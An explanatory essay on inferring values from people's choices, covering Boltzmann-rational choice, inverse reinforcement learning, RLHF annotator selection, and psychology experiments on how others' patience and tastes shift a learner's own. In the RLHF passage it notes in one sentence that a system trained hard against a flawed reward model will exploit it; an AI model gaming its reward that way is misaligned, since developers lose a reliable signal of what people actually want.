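# Whose Preferences to Weight When Learning Values from Observed Choices

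## What does it mean to learn values from people's choices?

Learning values from choices means inferring what people care about from what they do. Economists have built formal models for this since the 1970s, psychologists study how people infer one another's values, and engineers use it to give AI systems goals that nobody has managed to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the economic and engineering work. The largest published engineering application they know of used Google Maps data from 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimate improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

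Anyone who learns this way has to decide whose choices to use and how much weight to give them. For example, suppose ten people are eating in a restaurant, and eight ordered the steak and two ordered the lentils. A newcomer who has tried neither dish must order. Whether the majority's choice is a good reason to have the steak depends on who the diners are, what they knew, what they paid and why they ordered as they did.

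The ten diners are the newcomer's teachers. A teacher is anyone whose choices a learner uses as evidence, whether or not they mean to teach. The target is the person or group whose values the learner is trying to learn. A newcomer ordering their own dinner is their own target. An AI system that orders lunch for an office is also a learner, but its target is the office.

### Taste, belief and choice

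Taste, or preference, is how much a person values the features of an option. *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want* (Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan, 2016) defines it strictly as the function that maps a thing's features directly to its value for the person. In the paper's example, someone who used to choose oranges over apples learns that oranges do not sell and switches to apples. The person's choice and belief about the market have changed, but their taste for oranges has not.

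In the restaurant, a diner's tastes cover things like richness, meat and cost, while beliefs concern facts, such as whether the kitchen overcooks the steak or puts bacon in the lentils. The newcomer sees only the order. A man who loves lentils but has heard that this kitchen ruins them will order steak, and the newcomer can't tell him apart from a man who loves steak.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) consider a person who may be walking towards a noodle shop that has closed. If the walker believes the shop is open, a strong liking for noodles explains the route best. If the walker knows it is closed, an observer can't learn from the route whether they like noodles. So the observer has to estimate the walker's beliefs and tastes together, from the same few steps.

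### Putting numbers on values

A reward function, which some sources call a utility function, assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how good it is for someone. For chess it is easy to write down: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Most of what people want has no such scoring rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to write the score as a function of the robot's sensors. This is why researchers are interested in inferring reward functions from people.

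That requires some account of how reward turns into choice. People do not pick the better option every time, so the usual account is probabilistic. In Boltzmann-rational choice, the probability that someone picks option c is

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the option, the sum runs over every option c′ that the person could have picked, and β is the person's reliability, meaning how closely their choices track the reward function. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, they pick the best option almost every time. Some papers use a temperature instead, which runs the other way: a high temperature means a low β.

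With only two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, in which nothing matters except the difference in reward:

P(steak) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(steak) − r(lentils))))

Say the steak is worth 3 to a diner and the lentils 2. The difference is 1, and with β = 1 the diner orders steak 73% of the time. Values of 103 and 102 would give the same 73%. Raising β to 2 brings the figure to 88%, but so does doubling the difference and leaving β at 1, so we can't tell from choices between two dishes alone whether the diner strongly prefers steak or chooses more reliably. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

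The formula does not specify why choices vary. Economists usually assume that the diner picks the best dish every time and that the observer is missing something, such as the diner's large lunch. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the same formula for a person who settles for an option that is, on average, good enough. An unexpected plate of lentils may therefore be a sensible decision or a small lapse under the same equation. Either way, the chance of picking the worse option falls towards zero as the gap in reward widens. Christiano and colleagues thought this overestimated human raters, who make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. They assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which caps the probability of picking the better option at 95%.

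### From choices back to values

A learner runs this model in reverse. It starts with a belief about what the reward function might be, works out how probable the observed choices would be under each candidate, and uses Bayes' rule to shift its belief towards the candidates that make those choices more probable. Jeon and colleagues show that many kinds of human behaviour fit this scheme, even switching a robot off, provided the learner is right about which options the person was choosing among.

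Suppose the newcomer to the restaurant starts with only two hypotheses, which are equally likely: the diners all value the steak 1 unit more than the lentils, or they all value the lentils 1 unit more than the steak. With β = 1, a steak order has probability 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second, so each steak order multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 2.7. Each lentil order divides them by the same factor. After eight steak orders and two lentil orders, the odds have been multiplied by this factor a net six times, making them about 400 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis.

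That is a lot of confidence to get from ten dinners. Much of it comes from the newcomer's assumptions that the diners share one taste, knew what was on offer, had no special deal on either dish, and ordered what they wanted to eat.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies the same reasoning to behaviour that unfolds over many steps, such as driving a route. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can under a given reward function. IRL works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would account for it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem and its main weakness, which is that many reward functions fit any given behaviour, including one that scores everything zero. IRL has an advantage over plain imitation because a reward function still applies when circumstances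 change. A newcomer who has only copied an order is stuck when the steak runs out, but one who has worked out that the diners like rich food can choose another dish.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators usually compare two outputs of a system and mark the one they prefer. Engineers fit a reward model, usually a neural network, to these judgements, typically with the Bradley–Terry formula. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the system so that its outputs score highly. Christiano and colleagues had people compare video clips one or two seconds long, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a standard sequence for language models: training on answers that people have written, then fitting the reward model, then reinforcement learning with a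 penalty for drifting too far from the first stage's model. The penalty is there because reward models have flaws, and a system trained hard enough to score highly will exploit them.

Developers do not always collect these judgements themselves. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, used an existing open reward model, so whoever shaped that model's scores indirectly helped train the new model.

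Demonstrations and comparisons also differ in how much a learner can infer from each. A diner's order from a full menu rules out more reward functions than a choice between two plates, because the diner passed over everything else on the menu. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, likewise found that demonstrations ruled out more reward functions than comparisons in a simulated task limited to five pieces of feedback. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out more, because they can involve any two outcomes, including ones that no competent person would demonstrate.

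### Two kinds of learner

The newcomer has a great advantage over an AI system because they have a palate. They have never tried this steak, but they have eaten other dinners and can check the diners' choices against that experience to judge who shares their tastes. In *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2025) give a formula for how much this similarity matters. The reward that a learner can expect from copying someone is proportional to the similarity of their tastes multiplied by how well that person satisfies their own tastes. A learner therefore gains little from copying an expert with very different tastes or a like-minded person who chooses badly. Taylor-Davies et al. note that most earlier strategies for choosing whom to copy considered only skill, which is enough for stickleback fish because they all want more food.

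An AI system has no past experiences of its own to consult when deciding which choices to learn from. Training gives it dispositions, but these come partly from the choices it learned from, so they are a poor check on whether those were the right choices to use. Someone therefore has to state what the system should learn.

If nobody decides whose preferences to weight, the training procedure determines it by default. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) openly describe how this happened with InstructGPT, an early set of OpenAI models trained by RLHF. They hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors followed the researchers' instructions and worked mostly on prompts from OpenAI's customers, so the system learned a small group's preferences as researchers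 and customers had shaped them. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these people are the right source. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Averaging their preferences may be wrong anyway. The researchers suggest that for text that disproportionately affects a minority group, one may want to give more weight to annotators who belong to that group.

Developers now publish documents that describe the values and behaviour they want their models to have. Anthropic (2026) trains its Claude models towards "the values described in Claude's constitution", and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. A developer with such a document still has to choose whose judgements count as evidence that a system follows it. Whether the document describes the right values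 and behaviour is a question for moral and political philosophy.

### Four changes to the restaurant

If the newcomer is a vegan, the orders are just as informative about the diners as before, and the odds that they like steak are still 400 to 1, but this now has almost no bearing on what the newcomer should eat. Taylor-Davies and colleagues use nearly the same case, in which a vegan will generally not want to copy a committed carnivore, even one who knows the menu better. The newcomer should watch the two people eating lentils, although the steak eaters outnumber them four to one. Those two deserve a higher relevance weight, which is the influence a teacher gets because their taste seems close to the target's. The newcomer cannot judge relevance from the plates alone, since one of the two may be a steak lover on doctor's orders. An AI system ordering for a vegan office should reason in the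 same way, weighting diners by how close their tastes seem to the office's, and its own lack of appetite is irrelevant.

Now suppose the steak is free, leaving the vegan aside. Perhaps all ten diners prefer the lentils by 1, but having to pay for them lowers their value by 2. The steak then comes out ahead by 1, and with β = 1 each diner orders it 73% of the time. Eight steaks in ten orders is therefore roughly what we should expect, even though everyone prefers lentils. If the steak is also free for the newcomer, ordering it may still be sensible. But the newcomer would be wrong to conclude that people here love steak and order it again next week at full price.

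Six of the eight steak eaters may also have picked a dish at random without reading the menu, in which case their β is 0. Each of their orders was equally likely under both hypotheses, so it multiplies the odds by 1. That leaves two steak orders against two lentil orders, and the odds fall from 400:1 to 1:1. These six may have exactly the newcomer's tastes, but their orders are not evidence of those tastes. A distracted diner with β = 0.5 still provides some evidence, multiplying the odds by about 1.6, compared with 2.7 for an attentive diner.

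However, low reliability poorly describes a diner who read last year's menu and wrongly believes that the lentils still come with bacon. That belief biases the diner's choices in the same direction every time, so observing more such diners does not help. Evans and colleagues argue that a learner should model false beliefs explicitly, because treating them as random noise can lead it to infer the wrong preferences.

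Finally, the restaurant might pay some diners to sit by the window and eat steak. As with the free steak, money changes what people order. But a discount would exist whether or not anybody was watching, and a newcomer who hears of it can allow for it. The restaurant pays the window diners because newcomers count plates, and if newcomers learn to ignore the window tables, it can move those diners to the back. The quality of the evidence therefore depends on how the learner uses it, and no fixed correction will stay right for long. People also choose with the learner in mind because they want to help. A regular might order the lentils mainly to show the newcomer that they are good. Larian and colleagues study roughly this kind of teacher, who selects feedback based on what the learner will get from it.

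Moutoussis and colleagues raised two of these questions together. They wrote that a person who treats other people's choices as evidence about their own tastes has to decide how far those people belong to the same reference group, and whether the choices show true tastes or could be strategic. They treat both questions as matters of epistemic trust, which is how far a learner takes another's behaviour as evidence. Their uncertainty-relevance model reduces that trust to a single number, the spread of tastes that the learner assumes within the group.

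## How far should another person's taste change what a learner believes about its own?

People often know their own tastes only roughly. Almost anyone would take £100 today over £101 in a year, and almost anyone would wait a week to turn £10 into £1,000, but few could name the point in between at which they would switch. Moutoussis and colleagues treat such a taste as something a person has to estimate, so other people's choices can serve as evidence about it. How far the learner should change its belief depends on how unsure it is to begin with and how alike it thinks people are.

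The researchers use patience as their example, for which economists have a standard formula. A reward R that arrives after a delay D is worth R / (1 + K × D) today, where K is the person's discount rate. Someone with K = 0.011 per day values £10 in 30 days at about £7.50 now. Someone with ten times that rate values it at about £2.30. Discount rates vary so widely that the researchers work with k, the natural logarithm of K, which is higher for less patient people. A tenfold difference in K is a difference of about 2.3 in k.

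### One learner and one other

The learner's true taste is k_s and the other person's is k_o. The learner estimates k_s from its own experience, with standard deviation σ_s, which is its taste uncertainty. It estimates k_o by watching the other person, with standard deviation σ_o, which shrinks as it sees more of that person's choices.

The learner's own person and the other person belong to the same reference group, which links their tastes. Tastes in the group scatter around a centre, k_r, with standard deviation σ_r, the reference dispersion. The learner starts with no idea where k_r lies, but it assumes a fixed value for σ_r.

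Suppose the learner uses its estimate of the other's taste as an estimate of its own. The estimate of the other may be wrong, which contributes a variance of σ_o². The other's taste and the learner's own may also each differ from the group's centre, and each difference contributes σ_r². These errors are independent, so the total variance is 2σ_r² + σ_o².

The learner now has two estimates of the same quantity. For normal distributions, Bayes' rule averages them in proportion to their precision, which is one divided by the variance. The weight on the other's taste is therefore

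w = [1/(2σ_r² + σ_o²)] / [1/σ_s² + 1/(2σ_r² + σ_o²)]

which simplifies to σ_s² / (σ_s² + 2σ_r² + σ_o²). The learner moves by w times the distance between the two estimates, so its best guess moves towards the other and never past them.

For example, say that σ_s = 1.2, σ_o = 0.3 and the other is 2.3 units less patient. Beforehand, the learner values £10 in 30 days at £7.50 and the other values it at £2.30. Where the learner ends up depends on σ_r:

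| Reference dispersion (σ_r) | Weight on the other (w) | Shift in k | New value of £10 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.63 | £3.70 |
| 1.13 | 0.35 | 0.81 | £5.70 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.17 | £7.20 |

The learner ends up closer to the other person's taste than to its own old estimate when σ_r is 0.5, but hardly moves when σ_r is 3. Studying the other person more closely would make little difference, since even perfect knowledge of their taste would raise the shift in the middle row only from 0.81 to 0.83.

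The weight also depends on the learner's uncertainty about its own taste, σ_s. A learner that is certain of its taste has σ_s = 0 and ignores everyone else's. One with no information about its own taste gives the other person's a weight close to 1 whatever σ_r is, because even weak evidence is better than none, though it remains very unsure of the result. An AI system that meets a new user is in roughly this position. The formula still applies if k_s stands for the user's taste and σ_s for the system's uncertainty about it, and the system will at first rely heavily on whatever data it has about other people.

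### Watching more people

Moutoussis and colleagues modelled only one other person, but their assumptions also settle what should happen with several. Suppose the learner watches n people who come independently from the same group, and knows each one's taste equally well. Each estimate misses the group's centre with variance σ_r² + σ_o², and averaging n of them divides this by n. Averaging does nothing about the learner's own distance from the centre. The joint evidence therefore has a variance of

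σ_r² + (σ_r² + σ_o²)/n

With n = 1, this formula gives 2σ_r² + σ_o², as before. As n grows, the formula's second term approaches zero and its first stays constant, so the variance never falls below σ_r², however much the learner observes.

Suppose σ_r is 1.13 and the people's tastes average 2.3 units from the learner's estimate of its own. The learner then shifts its estimate by 0.81 after watching one person, 1.16 after ten and 1.22 with unlimited people, when its original estimate still makes up 47% of its belief. Watching a crowd lets the learner find the middle of the group, but doesn't show which side of the middle its own taste is on. One person from a close-knit group can therefore shift the learner more than an unlimited crowd from a diverse one, and with σ_r at 0.5, a single person shifts it by 1.63.

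The newcomer in the restaurant reached odds of 400 to 1 by assuming that all the diners share one taste. If the newcomer shares it too, σ_r is 0, and the odds about the newcomer's own taste grow with every plate of steak. If σ_r is greater than 0, the newcomer can still become arbitrarily sure about the diners' average taste, but the odds about the newcomer's own taste level off.

Real crowds are usually less informative than the formula implies, because people are not independent draws. *The social contagion of temporal discounting in small social networks* (Bixter and Luhmann, 2021) studies direct and indirect influence on patience within small groups. Ten friends who have already influenced one another provide less information than ten strangers. A crowd also shows how much tastes vary, so a sensible learner would use it to revise σ_r, which the model does not allow. The dispersion it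 found would still limit how much it could learn about its own taste from the crowd. To do better, it has to try things for itself or find a group whose tastes are closer to its own, for instance by inferring from people's behaviour who resembles it, as Taylor-Davies and colleagues propose.

### The experiment

Moutoussis and colleagues tested the model on 738 people aged 14 to 24 in London and Cambridgeshire. Participants first made 60 choices for themselves between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. They then guessed what someone else would choose, and learned after each guess whether they were right. This phase ended when they got eight of the last ten right or had made 60 guesses. The other person was actually a computer simulation with an ordinary first name. The researchers set its k 2.3 units above or below the participant's. In the third phase, participants chose for themselves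 and for the other person in alternating blocks. The researchers paid each participant for one randomly selected choice they had made for themselves, so nobody earned anything by conforming.

The model depends on people being unsure of their own tastes, and the first phase gives evidence on whether they are. Two models could explain why people choose inconsistently. In the response-noise model, which is Boltzmann-rational choice again, a person knows their K exactly but sometimes picks the worse option. In the uncertain-taste model, a person draws a value of k from their belief about their own taste each time they choose, and always picks the better option for that value. Under this model, if the choice is between £5 now and £10 in 30 days, the point of indifference is k = −3.4, and someone whose belief centres on −4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2 will wait 82% of the time.

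The uncertain-taste model fitted better for 64% of participants. Under the response-noise model, impatient people seemed to choose more erratically, with a correlation of 0.55 between k and the logarithm of the noise, though there is no obvious reason why they should. This correlation disappeared under the uncertain-taste model.

But the margin was narrow. The average fits imply that both models typically gave a probability of about 67% to the choice a participant actually made, with the uncertain-taste model ahead by roughly half a percentage point. Moutoussis and colleagues also acknowledge that their model has the form of one with noise on a logarithmic scale. Interpreting that noise as uncertainty about taste matters only when people learn from someone else. So the first phase mildly supports the idea, and most of the evidence for it has to come from the shift.

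The vast majority of people shifted towards the other's taste without overtaking it, as the formula requires. The researchers then fitted the full model and calculated partial correlations, which relate two quantities while holding a third constant. The shift had a partial correlation of 0.61 with taste uncertainty and −0.56 with σ_r, so people moved further when they were less sure of their own taste and when their fitted reference dispersion was smaller.

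The mean fitted σ_r was 1.13, while tastes in the sample had a spread of about 2.7. If participants had treated the other person as a random member of the sample, the learner in the worked example would have shifted by about 0.2 instead of 0.8. Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that the experiment encouraged this trust, since participants may have assumed that the person researchers chose for them to study was especially relevant.

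### Did relevance cause the shift?

The experiment did not manipulate σ_r by, for example, telling some participants that their partner was a close match and others that their partner was a stranger from another country. The researchers estimated σ_r from the same choices that contained the shift, and every partner's taste was the same 2.3 units from the participant's own. Once a participant's own uncertainty is fixed, σ_r is the main quantity left in the formula that can explain how far they shifted. A negative correlation between σ_r and the shift is therefore close to inevitable, and is little evidence that participants were judging relevance. Moutoussis and colleagues concede that they have little independent evidence about σ_r.

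The correlation with taste uncertainty is better evidence, because that estimate partly reflects inconsistency in the first phase, before any influence has occurred. But the researchers fitted the estimate to all three phases together, so it isn't fully independent of the shift either.

Participants drifted somewhat towards patience, whichever kind of partner they had. The fitted model accounted for this with a smaller σ_r (1.06 against 1.21) and more taste uncertainty for people with patient partners. They may have felt closer to patient people, but they may also have just been getting used to the task, in which case the difference in σ_r would be misleading.

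Regression to the mean could also explain some of the apparent influence. For two-thirds of participants, the researchers chose a partner whose taste differed from the participant's in the direction of the expected population average. When a first measurement is noisy, the second tends to fall closer to the average, so these participants would seem to move towards their partners even without being influenced. The shift would look larger in people who choose erratically. Regression can't be the whole explanation, because it would have moved the remaining third away from their partners.

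Because the distance is fixed, the formula's assumption that the shift is proportional to that distance remains untested. On the formula's log scale, someone who discounts a thousand times as steeply as the learner should move it three times as far as someone who discounts ten times as steeply. A more sensible learner would start to doubt that it and the steeper discounter belonged to the same reference group.

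Priming and conformity are the obvious alternatives to the Bayesian account, and an earlier study tested both. Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues (2015), in *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability*, found a similar shift in a smaller sample. They then ran a version with the same stimuli and actions, but participants judged which side of an imaginary line a dot fell on instead of simulating someone else's preferences. Participants' own discount rates did not change, so repeating a pattern of responses does not seem to be enough to cause the shift. In another version, participants knew they were choosing on behalf of a computer, and their discount rates shifted about as much as before. This counts against conformity, because people have little reason to seek a computer's approval.

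The computer result is also hard to explain on the relevance account. A computer has no taste for money and no obvious place in anyone's reference group, so σ_r should be large and the shift small. Thomas, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults*, later asked participants whether they had believed that the others were real. Of the 87 who answered, 40% said yes. The researchers detected no difference in how far believers and sceptics shifted, though the evidence that there was no difference was weak. Either people trust an artificial agent as much as a peer, or the shift comes from something cruder than a judgement of similarity.

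Garvert and colleagues proposed a cruder mechanism. They argue from brain scans that the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, uses the same circuitry to compute value whoever the choice is for, so learning another person's values also changes one's own. In the scanner, learning about a new partner also shifted participants' beliefs about a partner they already knew toward the new partner's preferences. Shared circuitry would produce this shift, but so would Bayesian inference, because the new partner's choices are evidence about the group's centre, which bears on everyone in the group.

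Tastes may not change at all. Lee and Chung (2022), in *Characterization of the Core Determinants of Social Influence*, review experiments in which seeing another person's choice briefly adds value to that option, while the observer's underlying preference stays the same. This explanation fits the patience experiments poorly, since participants chose for themselves without seeing what the other person had picked. But participants kept returning to the other person's choices during the third phase, so that person's habits were still fresh in their minds, and it is unclear whether the new taste would have lasted until the following week.

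### What later experiments add

The evidence for the shift itself is good. Reiter, Moutoussis and colleagues (2021), in *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence*, followed 14- to 24-year-olds for about a year and a half, apparently in the same cohort. Taste uncertainty and the size of the shift fell together over that time, and at the start of the study the difference in uncertainty accounted for the difference in shift between younger and older participants. The model predicts this if people learn their own tastes as they grow up. Reiter and colleagues point out that people could also become more certain because they have stopped following others. They also found that under-18s who shifted more later reported larger gains in friendship quality, which would make equal sense if shifting reflected a wish to get along.

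A stronger test would vary uncertainty on purpose. Ciranka and van den Bos (2025), in *Internal uncertainty impacts social information use in risky choice across adolescence*, gave 166 people aged 10 to 26 a series of lotteries. Some lotteries showed the odds, while in others participants had to infer them from a sample. In half of the trials, participants also saw what someone else had chosen. Their model separated how unsure a person was from how responsive they were to other people in general. Uncertainty fell steadily with age and helped to explain why age groups differed in how much others influenced them. However, a participant who is unsure of the odds may follow someone else because that person seems to know the odds better, which is learning about beliefs, in the sense used here, rather than about taste.

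One result conflicts with the model. *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence* (Su, Garvert and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, 17 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 71 with none. The group with damage elsewhere was the least certain of its own patience, yet it shifted less than the group with medial prefrontal damage. The shift also did not correlate with how similar participants said they felt to the other person. Seventeen people with varied injuries are a weak basis for rejecting the model, and a difference in σ_r could explain the result. But if σ_r can explain any result and does not correlate with ratings of similarity, it is hard to say what it measures.

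Ratings of similarity predict influence better when the comparison is between kinds of partner. In *Older adults are relatively more susceptible to impulsive social influence*, Su, Garvert and colleagues (2024) tested 76 younger and 78 older adults, each with one partner more patient than themselves and one more impulsive. The uncertain-taste model again fitted best. Overall, participants felt more similar to the patient partner, by about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and their preferences moved further towards that partner's. The younger adults' preferences did not move towards the impulsive partner's.

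Thomas and colleagues found clear shifts towards patient partners in samples of 48 and 98 people, but only a marginal shift towards impulsive partners in the first sample and none in the second. Pan, Mi and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry for risk in *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity*. Their participants watched one cautious and one adventurous gambler, and moved further towards the cautious one. When the odds were partly hidden, participants still moved towards the gamblers they watched, but with no reliable difference between the two directions. Both of Pan, Mi and colleagues' findings held in a preregistered replication with 123 participants.

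### Is there a right answer to copy?

People may think patience and caution are wiser, which would explain the asymmetry more simply than supposing that they feel closer to patient and cautious people. If so, they are looking for the correct way to handle delay or risk, and they treat the other person as someone who may have found it.

The model in Devaine and Daunizeau's *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness* (2017) assumes that each environment has a single best way to weigh delay, risk or effort. The best level of patience, for example, depends on how often promised rewards fail to arrive. Each person starts with an inborn guess about the best policy and adjusts it with noisy experience. Someone else's attitude is then evidence about the best policy, so it is sensible to move towards it. In experiments on delay, risk and effort, people's attitudes did shift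 towards those of the agents they had watched.

With a single partner, this account looks much like the uncertainty-relevance model, but with many partners the two differ. If people truly differ in taste, σ_r² remains no matter how many of them the learner watches. If they differ only because each has made different errors in estimating the same thing, a learner who understands how the errors arise can average them out. With enough independent people, its own initial opinion would end up with almost no weight, compared with 47% in the earlier example. An experiment could test this by adding more and more partners. The patience experiments described here used one or two.

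How far a learner should revise its beliefs about its own taste depends partly on what it is unsure about. A large enough crowd of diners can show a newcomer whether a restaurant cooks lentils well, because that question has one answer, but the crowd can't settle whether the newcomer likes lentils. Patience seems to involve both kinds of uncertainty, which may be why the experiments on it are so hard to interpret.

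### Seeing others through one's own taste

A learner's own taste is also evidence about another person's if the two belong to the same group. In the uncertainty-relevance model, the weight that the learner should give to its own taste when estimating the other's is σ_o² / (σ_o² + 2σ_r² + σ_s²). With the other values as before, this weight is about 50% when the learner has seen few choices and σ_o is, say, 2. It drops to 2% when σ_o has fallen to 0.3. A learner should therefore begin by assuming that others are something like itself and drop the assumption as evidence arrives.

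In *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) tested how people's own tastes affect how they learn someone else's. Thirty-one hungry participants bid on snacks to show what they liked, then learned which item a partner had chosen from each of 20 pairs. They saw every pair 30 times, with feedback that was correct 80% of the time, and earned a penny for each right answer. They made more mistakes on pairs where the partner's preference differed from their own, especially at the start.

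The effect shrank but did not go away. In the last ten rounds, when participants had stopped improving, they still made more errors where they disagreed with their partner. In the best-fitting model, participants started out believing that their partner shared their taste, then revised that belief as they saw evidence. The model also included a separate pull towards their own favourite each time they chose, which evidence did not weaken. The formula supports only the first of these influences.

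A second group of 30 did the same task without hearing about a partner. They thought they were learning which item in each pair was correct, and their own tastes affected their answers in much the same way. So part of what looks like a belief that other people are like oneself is a more general habit of expecting what one likes to be right. The group who knew about the partner were more accurate on their first guesses, before any feedback, apparently because they allowed for what most people like. They could favour a popular chocolate bar even if they preferred the mints.

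In simulations, Tarantola and colleagues found that learners who drew on their own preferences to predict another person's choices did better on average than neutral learners. This helped because participants agreed with their partners about 62% of the time, excluding pairs of options with no clear favourite. People with unusual tastes would presumably do worse.

*Self-other generalisation shapes social interaction and is disrupted in borderline personality disorder* treats projecting one's own preferences onto others and absorbing theirs as separable, and compares models in which people do one, both or neither. If people do both, they can easily count the same evidence twice. In the uncertainty-relevance model, the learner updates its own taste from the other person's actual choices. Suppose it instead used an impression of the other person already biased towards its own taste. With σ_o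 at 2, someone 2.3 units away would seem only about 1.15 units away, and the learner would move about half as far as it should.

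## How does a learner find out who shares its preferences?

In the uncertainty-relevance model, the learner assumes a value for σ_r and applies it to everyone it watches. A learner that knows some of its own preferences can do better by comparing each person's choices with them and relying on the people whose choices match.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues turned this idea into a model and tested it on people. The learner in their model has to choose between options it can't see properly, but it can copy any of several others who have already chosen.

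### Scoring a match

The learner starts with the same neutral belief about everyone's tastes and infers each teacher's reward function by running Boltzmann-rational choice in reverse. Then it scores how well the result matches its own reward function. Taylor-Davies and colleagues put the taste for each feature on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference, and define

similarity = Σ |u_i − 0.5| × (1 − |u_i − v_i|)

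where u_i is the learner's taste for feature i and v_i is the teacher's. The term |u_i − 0.5| is large for features that the learner feels strongly about and zero for those it doesn't care about, so disagreement over the latter costs the teacher nothing. Since the learner is unsure of the teacher's tastes, it averages the score over everything they might be. If s_m is the average score for teacher m, the learner copies that teacher with probability

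P(copy m) = exp(κ × s_m) / Σ exp(κ × s_m′)

which is Boltzmann-rational choice again, with teachers in place of dishes and κ in place of β.

Suppose a newcomer dislikes meat (0.1), is indifferent to spice (0.5), and already knows two diners' tastes well. The first diner's taste for meat is 0.2 and the second's is 0.9. The first diner scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the second 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, regardless of their tastes for spice. With κ = 5, converted from the temperature the researchers used in their first experiment, the newcomer copies the first diner 80% of the time. Someone who only wanted the best possible dinner would copy that diner every time, but the rule has to describe people, who choose inconsistently.

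Skill does not appear in the score, because Taylor-Davies and colleagues assume here that all teachers are equally competent.

### Judging strangers

Most of the people a learner might copy are strangers, whose choices it has never seen. It may still know something about them from how they look or talk. The model supposes that people fall into hidden groups, and that a person's group influences both their tastes and the cues they display, such as clothes or an accent. By watching some members of each group, the learner finds out which cues go with which tastes. It can then predict a stranger's tastes from a cue φ:

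P(taste | φ) = Σ_z P(taste | group z) × P(group z | φ)

The learner uses these probabilities to average the similarity score, and copies strangers by the same rule as before. It doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance, because the model leaves some chance that each new person is the first member of a new group. Otherwise, the model places them in an existing group with a probability proportional to the group's size, so it tends to divide a population into a few large groups.

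Suppose half the restaurant's customers belong to a group in which 80% like lentils, and half to a group in which 30% do. In the first group 90% arrive with a cycle helmet, and in the second 20% do. A stranger with a helmet then has a 0.82 probability of belonging to the first group and a 0.71 probability of liking lentils. A stranger without one has a 0.36 probability of liking lentils. If helmets were equally common in both groups, the newcomer would learn nothing from them, and the probability of liking lentils would be 0.55 for everybody.

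Whether the newcomer came by bike makes no difference to these sums. A learner with an ingroup bias, by contrast, prefers to copy people who seem to be in its own group, whatever that group's tastes are. Psychologists have often found this bias. As Taylor-Davies and colleagues recount, many children would rather learn from people of their own sex or with a native accent, and Montrey and Shultz found the bias even among people they had sorted at random into colour-coded groups. But children also often prefer to learn from adults than from other children, which ingroup bias can't explain. Taylor-Davies and colleagues think both patterns could come from one strategy, in which people use group membership as far as it predicts who is worth copying.

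### Whom do people copy?

In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023) had 150 people in Britain play a computer game where they moved around a grid collecting coloured gems. Participants knew how many points the first few colours were worth to them. They watched two computer-controlled players, only one of whom wanted the same gems as they did. The game then hid the gems from 72 participants, who could see only which way each player had gone. On each of two levels, 63 of the 72 followed the player who shared their preferences.

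In 2025, Taylor-Davies and colleagues reported that 126 of 144 paths in their Experiment 1 followed the like-minded player, exactly double the other paper's 63 of 72. The number of people recruited, average pay and average duration are also the same in both papers. These are almost certainly the same data, so the finding rests on 72 people who each chose twice.

It is also less about taste than it seems. The participants already knew what they wanted and used the like-minded player's choice only to find out where it was. The other player's choice would have been nearly as useful, because there were only two paths and a participant could take the one that player had avoided.

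The next two levels of the 2023 study are more relevant to learning one's own tastes. The same 72 people could now see the gems, but the colours were new and nobody had told them what these were worth. On the first of these levels, 50 people went the same way as the player who had shared their taste before, and on the second, 55 did. Taylor-Davies and colleagues compare this to ordering a meal in a country whose food you don't know by copying a friend who usually shares your taste. Learners who consult others because they are unsure what they like can still find a match in an area where they know their own taste, then copy that person in an area where they don't. This was bound to work in the game because the researchers had given the like-minded player the participant's whole reward function. The participants evidently expected it to work, but the experiment can't show how often it would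 in real life.

The other 78 people met the original two players, then watched them choose alongside two new ones, without collecting anything themselves. One new player made the same choices as the original player who shared the participant's taste. When participants then had to choose between unknown gems and could copy only the new players, 52 of the 78 followed the right one. On the next level only 41 did, which is no better than chance. The researchers suspect that some people were curious about the gem they had passed up, although this was the last level and the knowledge could no longer earn them anything. Only 16 of the 78 wrote in their explanations that they had transferred their trust from an old player to a new one. Across the whole study, 53 people mentioned choosing at random. These results are weak evidence that people can tell who shares their preferences by comparing a new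 player with one they already know.

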